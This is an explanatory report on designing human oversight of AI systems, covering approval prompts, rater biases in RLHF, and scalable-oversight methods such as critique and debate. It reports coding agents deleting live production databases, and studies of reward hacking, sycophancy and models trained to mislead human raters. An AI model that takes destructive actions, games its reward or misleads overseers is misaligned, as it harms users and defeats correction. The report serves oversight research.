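# Human-in-the-loop protocols for AI systems and the experiments used to design them

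## What is a human-in-the-loop protocol?

A human-in-the-loop protocol is a set of rules for who judges an AI system's work, when they judge it, what information they use, and how their judgment affects the system. The person who judges is called the overseer, though in many experiments another AI model takes this role. Some protocols apply during training, when people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model based on those comparisons. Others apply once the system is in use, such as when a programming assistant pauses for permission before running a command.

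Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises a consequential action. In machine learning, it refers to people whose interactions with a system serve to train it further. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and using other software along the way. Its user may have all three roles at once, in addition to the work they opened the program to do.

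### Five design choices

Designing a human-in-the-loop protocol involves five choices, whether made deliberately or by default. The first is who judges, which may be the user, a hired rater, a specialist or another model. The second is what the overseer sees, which may be the system's raw output, a log of its actions, or the system's own account of those actions. The third is which answers the overseer can give. A correction carries more information than a yes or a no, and an overseer who can only approve or refuse cannot refer the question to someone better qualified. The fourth is whether the overseer judges before every action, before certain actions only, or after the work is done. The fifth is whether the answer affects only the action in question or also changes how the system behaves from then on.

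That effect distinguishes two loops that people often confuse. In the training loop, developers use judgements of a model's outputs to change the model, commonly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In the run-time loop, a person approves, corrects or stops a system while it is working, without changing the model. A careless judgement at run time lets one bad action through, whereas a careless judgement in training pushes the model towards the kind of output the rater failed to catch, which affects every later user.

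The two loops can also connect. Developers often evaluate deployed agents by completion rates and signs of user disapproval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if these signals are also used in training, the model may drift towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, because tired overseers approve quickly and training counts their approvals as successes. They offer no experiment showing that this happens, but it would not require bad intent from anyone, only that people sometimes approve actions that don't deserve approval.

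### In, on and over the loop

People can stand in different places relative to a running system. Part of the vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where Bonnie Docherty's 2012 report for Human Rights Watch distinguished weapons that act only on a human command from weapons whose action a person can merely abort. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the version now common for AI:

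| Position | What the person does | Where it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | Bail, diagnosis, large loans | Rubber-stamping when cases come fast |
| On the loop | Watches, and intervenes in exceptions | Fraud alerts, content moderation | Fading vigilance, too many alerts |
| Over the loop | Sets objectives and reviews totals | Approval of a deployment, periodic audits | Individual harm comes to light late |

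They advise organisations to combine the positions according to the stakes. For example, a lender might review totals for ordinary loans and require a person's approval for loans above a certain sum. They consider it impossible for a person to approve every action an agent takes on a long task, and suggest requiring approval for certain classes of action, along with a review queue and a record of what the agent did.

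Baum and Laux instead distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this distinction. On their account, a person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which produces no output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop stands outside the process and can prevent, change or override its output. Oversight in the proper sense is then the role of a person on the loop, and an approval given out of habit is just another step in production. This is stricter than ordinary usage and would exclude many arrangements that companies describe as oversight, but it explains how an organisation can add an approval step and be no safer.

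### A coding agent and a database table

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up an application's database. The agent finds a table named `customers_old` that is no longer used and prepares a command to delete it, but the command mistakenly names `customers`, the live table.

The developer is the obvious overseer, but she is inclined to say yes because she wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an output should not benefit from its approval. Here, that would mean sending the question to a database administrator, which would take up a colleague's time and cause some delay.

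Her permitted answers might be "allow" and "refuse". If the designer adds "allow this kind of command from now on", one answer becomes a standing rule, and she won't be asked about the next deletion. If the designer adds "list the contents first", she can gather evidence before she answers. The designer must also decide what a refusal does. It may block only this command, so the agent can try another route to the same result, or it may withdraw the agent's permission to delete anything. The company may also keep her answer as training data.

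An agent that asks its supervisor for approval before every command will present a deletion as perhaps the fortieth question of the afternoon. If it asks only before dangerous commands, the deletion stands out, as long as someone has listed the right commands. If no rule requires the agent to ask, the supervisor has no chance to judge the command. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database (the live one that customers depend on) of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because the cloud provider's interface let a single call erase the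 data without confirmation and the backups were on the same storage volume.

The remaining choice is what the developer sees. Hold the other four fixed, let the agent ask her before it deletes the table, and vary only the display:

| Display | Errors she can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary: "Removing an unused table" | A deletion she does not want at all | The wrong table name, the wrong database |
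| The command: `DROP TABLE customers;` | The wrong table name | Which database the command will reach |
| The command, the database's name, and a dry run (a rehearsal that lists the effects without causing them) | The wrong table, the wrong database, the size of the loss | Whether a usable backup exists |

A reviewer who sees only the summary cannot save the table, however careful they are, because the screen shows no evidence of the error. Developers still rely on such accounts. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An auditor can test that assumption by comparing the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions, but only after the table is lost.

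The literal command is better evidence, but it can still mislead. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, a Claude Opus 5 coding agent reset the live database of a developer's personal project on 28 July 2026, and all 22 tables were lost. The agent had run `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a comparison. Prisma, a tool for managing databases, can use a disposable "shadow database" to work out what the real one should look like, and the agent had given it the live database's address for this purpose. The company behind Prisma explains that a shadow database "gets wiped at the start of every run, with no prompt". *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report that draws on the developer's Reddit post, adds that the developer had let the agent run commands and repair the schema on its own. Most of the content was later recovered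 from backups and other sources.

An approval prompt would have helped here only if the developer knew what a shadow database was and recognised the address. A rule requiring confirmation for commands containing "drop" or "truncate" would not have applied to this one. Antipov lists `prisma migrate` among the commands that need confirmation, and recommends separate test databases and read-only access by default. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a new version of Prisma with no shadow database and no reset command. If designers can remove a hazard like that, they don't have to rely on a person to spot it.

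### From control rooms to scalable oversight

Engineers faced these difficulties long before coding agents existed. In what they call supervisory control, a computer runs the machinery while a person sets its goals, monitors its work and steps in when something goes wrong. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the idea in an early and influential 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles.

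*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automation affects human operators, using examples mostly from process plants and some from aircraft. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, including taking over when the automation fails. But manual skill decays without use, and knowledge of the plant develops only through practice and feedback. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture.

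Citing vigilance studies that go back to 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task", and thought that a person could at most judge at a higher level whether the decisions seemed acceptable. The paper is a short review and reports no measurements of its own, but several of its recommendations apply directly to agents. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that a computer whose decisions a person must check in detail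 has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for a related problem in machine learning, in which designers can evaluate what they really want, but doing so takes too much time or effort to do often. For an office-cleaning robot, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides dirt under the rug scores well. The paper proposed combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick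 checks. In one framework, the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and must learn which quick checks predict it, and under what conditions. The paper also noted that a person asked to vet risky actions may be unable to keep up, because there are too many or they come too fast.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis of "scalable oversight" to the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two definitions. The difference matters for design because more hours of human attention would solve the 2016 problem, if enough were available, but might not solve the 2022 one. An overseer could look for a week and still miss the flaw. Most current research on scalable oversight addresses this harder problem, and the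 rest of this report uses the term in that sense. The 2026 paper found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Why a person in place is not enough

An overseer with the skill and evidence to catch an error may still miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little attention to evidence against it. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 1999 flight study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. They also cite Tschandl and colleagues (2020), who found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

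Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A developer who is sure that the old table is no longer used may search the code for `customers_old`, find nothing, and feel reassured, without reading the name in the command. Her confirmation bias would be just as strong if a colleague had typed the command instead of a machine, but there would be no automation bias, because that requires an automated system.

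In practice the two reinforce each other, because an overseer can take a belief from the machine's proposal and then try to confirm it. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as anchoring. One remedy is to have the overseer record a view before seeing the recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike designs that curb their reliance on the system.

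*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an organisation must provide before oversight can work. It defines oversight as deliberate activity by one or more people who monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. It measures effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so counting approvals or hours on watch would not be enough. Overseers repeatedly monitor the system, assess risk, decide what to do and intervene, and Gaube and colleagues want this cycle to run at several levels. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a faulty report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports.

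Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. In the July 2026 case, the display had to include the live database's address, the layout had to keep the address from getting lost in a long line of text, and the developer had to know what Prisma would do to that database. Gaube and colleagues point out that prior beliefs shape interpretation, so confirmation bias can affect it. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable intervention must exist at that moment, since a stop button is of little use after the data has been deleted.

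They also distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, since the person must find faulty outputs among sound ones and decide which to override. Synergy, which other researchers call complementarity, requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone, so the person must also avoid overriding correct outputs. An overseer who refused everything would have saved the customers table but made the agent useless.

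The framework grew out of a research seminar in 2025. Its creators tried out its template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and in the hiring case they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. That supports using the template as a checklist, but the four cases did not test whether organisations that satisfy every item suffer less harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control, and that when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the overseer instead of on those who designed the system.

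## How does human judgement become a training signal, and which errors come with it?

In the training loop, an overseer often just reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many thousands of these choices to change a model. Suppose a user writes, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, right?" One answer agrees and adds some history, while the other corrects the mistake. Whether the model later corrects such users depends on which answer raters tend to pick and how developers use those choices.

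### From comparisons to a changed model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on curated examples of prompts and responses. Next, they sample several answers to each new prompt, ask raters to compare them, and train a second model, called the reward model, on the raters' choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like the answer. It can grade millions of answers without a person reading them. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

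The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards `r_A` and `r_B`, then

`P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))`

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better answer about a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to work out rewards from raters' choices. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the correction about the Great Wall, its reward should be about 1 point higher than the other answer's. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a reward of 6 has no meaning by itself.

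A reward model is most reliable on answers like those the raters compared, so developers penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard version, in which training maximises

`average reward − drift / pressure`

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's. Pressure is a number the developers choose, and a high value reduces the penalty for drift. Real training only approximates the problem's exact solution, which is to multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(pressure × reward) and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

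The choice of raters also shapes the signal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose and guided the raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions. The researchers wrote the raters' guidelines, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This kind of screening removes careful raters who disagree with the researchers along with careless ones.

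### Other kinds of feedback, and what laboratories use

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models the rater as a channel of limited capacity, which loses information when the person forms a judgement and again when they express it. Other kinds of feedback can carry more information. A demonstration gives the model a complete good answer, but only for tasks that people can do well. A correction shows where an answer went wrong and what should replace it, but takes longer to give than a preference. A person can also block an action during training before it takes effect, which prevents damage but does not by itself show the system what to do instead. Raters who mark each step of a solution (process supervision) can show where an error occurred, while those who mark only the final result (outcome supervision) can show only that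 it is wrong. Marking each step requires many more judgements.

Developers can also write down principles and have an AI model use them to compare answers. According to *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), Anthropic's Constitutional AI method first used AI feedback to make the model less harmful and human feedback to make it more helpful. The AI's judgements are cheap and plentiful, but people still choose the principles, and the AI has to interpret them.

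Leading laboratories publish only parts of their current training recipes, but public evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they combine several kinds of feedback. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that OpenAI trains later reward models on the answers. Anthropic trains its production models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, among other things. When unit tests or a proof checker can check the result, the reward need not come from human preferences. Preference signals still matter enough to cause problems. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI said a model's behaviour had worsened because short-term preference signals were given too much weight.

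### Why more raters do not remove a shared error

If the correction in the Great Wall example deserves a reward 1 point higher than the agreeing answer, error-free raters would choose it 73% of the time. But raters could make random or systematic mistakes. In the random case, one comparison in five would be a coin flip, because the rater is tired or clicks the wrong button. In the systematic case, every rater would pay attention but find agreement pleasant, which adds 1.5 points to the agreeing answer. That answer would then be half a point ahead, and raters would choose the correction only 38% of the time.

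| Raters' error | Share choosing the correction | Chance that the wrong answer leads after 10 comparisons | After 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3% | Almost nil |
| Random | 68% | 6% | Almost nil |
| Systematic | 38% | 69% | Almost certain |

More comparisons reduce the random error but make the systematic one worse, because the correction's chance of coming out ahead by luck falls from 13% with ten comparisons to practically zero with a thousand.

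Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias that raters share survives averaging even if every rater judges independently. Correlation between raters' errors is a further problem because it reduces the effective number of independent opinions. If the errors of 100 raters have a correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as precise as that of nine independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful working conditions shift many raters' preferences at once, perhaps when the same people move between screening disturbing content and comparing answers. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no new data.

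There is better evidence that raters' inconsistency is systematic and tends in particular directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in the two preference datasets they examined in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This shows how much the "human preference" in a dataset depends on whose answers the developers keep, but not that the filtered labels are right. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some responses express no preference at all, since people asked about something they have never considered often produce an answer on the spot.

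### How optimisation finds the error

Training can amplify a bias among raters as well as reproduce it, because optimisation favours any answer that scores well, whether the answer is good or the reward model overrates it. Reward hacking means raising the score given by an imperfect judge or reward model without doing the task better. It can happen whenever the score and the goal differ and the search is extensive enough to find the difference, even if the model has no intention to cheat.

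The exact solution above shows how quickly the gap can grow. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about the Great Wall 10% of the time and corrects the mistake otherwise, and the reward model has learned the half-point advantage for agreement. With the same rater judgements in each case, the trained model agrees 15% of the time at a pressure of 1, 45% at a pressure of 4, and 86% at a pressure of 8.

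Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. They prove that optimisation increases it when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. The size of the increase also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If it almost never does, training has very little to amplify.

They then looked for such gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. In a second test, they sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured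 agreement, and less often on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but commercial reward models may differ from the public ones tested.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, and Sharma and colleagues found earlier that raters prefer answers matching a user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from users should produce more sycophancy than feedback from separate raters, because a person who rates answers to their own question may share the misconception in it. If so, ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons are a riskier source of feedback than hired raters, but they did not test this.

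Reward hacking may also affect a model's behaviour outside the task where it learned to hack. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that discovered reward hacks in coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tasks.

### More convincing without being more correct

The best-known experiment on how this affects human overseers is now contested. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They did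 not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model fitted to judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model fitted to general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
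| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The story model's invented quotations became more persuasive and its arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions, so reduced effort does not explain the result.

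Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the software cut the story model's passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, though their paper does not mention the truncation.

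When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, however, so truncation alone does not explain the first result. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code.

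The measurements on people are therefore still valid, but they apply to a model trained against a judge who cannot check the facts, which is a narrower situation than the title suggests. They are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF on questions that the reward model can check. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in production systems trained on users' feedback.

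### The case that alignment is a human problem

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from errors like these. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They argue that alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people would prefer, is largely a problem about people, because human judgement enters at every stage. People curate the training data, compare outputs, audit the finished system and oversee it in use. Yet researchers have done little work on the psychology of those judgements.

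They name five bottlenecks. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values conflict, and they can attend to only so much output. They also have a limited ability to work out what would have happened otherwise, and they struggle to verify work beyond their expertise. These problems need different remedies. More staff would ease a shortage of attention but would not help raters who lack the expertise to check a proof. Contested values are not an error, and averaging two people's opposing values may produce a position neither holds.

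*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists some of the biases. An irrelevant third option can change which of two other options people prefer, a number they saw earlier can pull their estimates towards it, and people often stop searching once they find something acceptable. Psychologists have documented these effects for decades but have rarely studied them in judgements of open-ended text, so the size of the effects in preference data is mostly unknown.

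One objection is that laboratories can rely less on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason for interest in explicit rules and supervision by AI models, which might not inherit raters' biases. Voudouris and colleagues could answer that people still write the rules and the tests, and decide whether the result is acceptable. That seems right, but it changes the problem, because a missing test case is a mistake in specification, which the psychology of flattery does little to help prevent. Raters' biases matter most for work that can't be checked automatically, such as advice, research judgement and long reports.

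### Repairs: confidence, time and assumed rationality

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, asks whether developers should give more weight to judgements that raters are confident about, or less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Either would help if raters are less confident when they are wrong. But Wen and colleagues found that raters on the story task accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after RLHF. Weighting by confidence would have given those mistakes extra influence. However, the study's payment scheme discouraged raters from reporting uncertainty, so the confidence figures may not reflect how sure they were.

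Agreement between raters is another possible sign of reliability. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Ranking a correct and an incorrect group answer by how much the raters agreed would put the correct one higher about 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The stated confidence of two AI models did somewhat better on their own answers, at 68% and 73%. Agreement is therefore a weak sign that an answer is correct, as one would expect if raters often make the same mistakes.

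Confidence has worked better when the labels come from a model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers had a small model label a public preference dataset, kept the 30% of labels with the highest confidence, and trained a larger model on them. The larger model scored 71.3% on their accuracy measure, compared with 63.2% when trained on all of the small model's labels and 61.8% when trained on the human labels. This result does not show whether people's stated confidence would work as well.

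Response times could supply a similar signal without asking raters anything extra. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a psychological model in which people choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are nearly tied. A fast choice suggests a large reward difference, which an ordinary comparison does not record. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how such data can recover a population's average preference without identifying the raters, and notes that standard datasets do not log response times. But neither method would necessarily correct a bias that raters share. For example, if raters quickly choose a flattering answer, their speed would be treated as evidence that they strongly prefer it.

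Giving raters more time may improve their judgements, but it also means they judge fewer answers. AISI leaves open whether this trade-off is worthwhile, and suggests that people should decide quickly on very hard questions as well as very easy ones. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in completion time did not consistently come with higher accuracy, but they were comparing raters with different kinds of AI assistance, so their results do not isolate the effect of more time to reflect. An experiment that varied only the time allowed, and then trained models on the resulting labels, would better test whether the extra time is worth the lost data.

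Another approach corrects the reward rather than the labels. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not train a model this way. The method also needs a detector that can recognise even implied agreement, and training may exploit that detector's errors too.

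The third repair changes how rational the reward model assumes raters to be. A fuller version of the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the reward difference by a number called β:

`P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))`

With β at 1, a rater has a 73% chance of choosing a response with a one-point advantage. With β at 0.1, the chance is 52%, so the choice is nearly random and should barely change the learned rewards. Developers usually use one β for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes versions with a separate β for each rater, but many of these assume that a person is equally expert in every context.

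*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets the rationality parameter β separately for each comparison. An AI judge estimates how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a higher estimate lowers β. The judge considers the choice as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps their full influence.

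The training labels for a large set of questions about cognitive biases favoured the biased answer three times out of four. After training with an ordinary fixed β, the model answered correctly about 2% of the time. With the adjusted β, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness did not change significantly. The adjusted β also gave better results on a smaller dataset, but that test contained only 21 questions, and the gain over the model before training was not statistically significant.

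Horter and colleagues simulated these biased labels rather than collecting them from people, using questions with known answers and biases that have names and textbook descriptions. The benefit also depended heavily on the AI judge. For the 21 kinds of bias it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the gain over the fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points, while for the four where it was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a model discount people's choices. Doing so could be justified in the Great Wall case, because an AI judge can identify the agreeing answer as false. The judge would have little basis for deciding whose choice to discount on work that neither it nor the raters can check.

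## How could a person judge work they could not do themselves?

Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Few people could work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to 8,051, but anyone told "83 and 97" can confirm the answer with a pencil in a minute. If programs, proofs and research reports are also easier to check than to produce, a person could supervise a system that is better than any human at producing them.

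Checking work is not always easier than doing it. A claim that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself leaves a checker with nothing to multiply, and the obvious check is to divide by each of the 24 primes up to 89. Many claims that matter in oversight have this form, such as "this program has no security holes". A single error among thousands of sound lines can also be as hard to find as the lines were to write. Wen and colleagues' student raters often missed faults in programs even though they could run tests.

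A judge is an overseer who must decide whether an answer or argument is correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much help the judge needs. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. For harder tasks, they need someone to point out flaws, and someone else to point out any mistakes in that criticism. The proposals below use AI systems to supply this help.

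### Critique by a second model

In critique, a second model reads the first model's work and lists specific faults, and the person checks those faults instead of the whole work. In the earlier database example, a critic could point out that the plan refers to `customers_old` but the command uses `customers`. The developer can confirm this in seconds, even if she would never have noticed it herself.

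A person can easily confirm a correct criticism, but when a critic finds no faults, it is hard to tell whether the work is sound or the critic is too weak to find them. If developers train a critic by rewarding it whenever a person accepts its criticism, they also reward it for inventing plausible faults.

One remedy is to let the model that did the work respond to the reviewing model's criticism. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exchange about a large code change. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step, the reviewing model disputes what one library function does, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewing model replies that the production system runs a different version of the library,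 so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

Developers already use a short form of this exchange. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has relied on one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

### Splitting a task into parts

A person can also break a question they cannot answer into smaller ones. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a model answers the smaller questions and the person combines the answers. For example, to judge whether a 300-page contract exposes a company to unlimited liability, the person might ask which clauses mention liability, what each one says, and whether any other clause overrides them.

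Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the model can answer sub-questions as hard as the original question, so the person can start with a harder one. Irving and colleagues explain that because human time is scarce, developers also train models to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, splits up the evaluation instead. Suppose nobody can judge a model's design for a computer chip as a whole. Developers first train AI assistants on narrower jobs that people can judge, such as estimating how much heat a chip will give off. People then use the assistants' reports to score whole designs, and a reward model learns from those scores.

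Both methods fail if small errors add up. If a conclusion requires 1,000 correct sub-answers, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, all of them will be correct only 37% of the time. The person, or the model imitating them, must also think of the right sub-questions, which is hard when thousands might be relevant and only one exposes the problem.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and the opponent's job is to find the question that exposes the problem. In the version by Irving and colleagues, the debaters see the same question and each state an answer. Neither is assigned a false answer, and both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards each debater only for winning, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

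In one example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A debater who then suggests Hawaii should lose, because changing the subject concedes the point. The debate therefore follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between professionals helps an amateur tell which of them is better.

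The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a false statement gives the opponent a way to win, and training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. Irving and colleagues present the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They admit that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They argue that rewarding both debaters for honesty would not help, because nobody has an independent measure of honesty and the debaters could agree on a consistent lie.

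### What a limited judge can decide in theory

The case for debate draws on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. Theorists use this as a rough definition of feasible work. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It includes problems for which the best known methods take exponential time, meaning that each extra digit of input multiplies the work.

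Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and let the debaters have unlimited computing power. The more turns the debaters take, the harder the questions the judge can settle:

| Who speaks before the judge decides | When the answer is "yes" | Problems covered | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge works it out alone | P | Supervised learning |
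| Alice | Alice can state something that convinces the judge | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Alice, then Bob | Alice has a statement that Bob cannot refute | Σ₂P, one level above NP | Two-round games |
| Both, for polynomially many turns | Alice can win whatever Bob says | PSPACE | Longer games |

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The proof uses the standard result that any such problem can be written as "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move...", which is also the structure of a two-player game.

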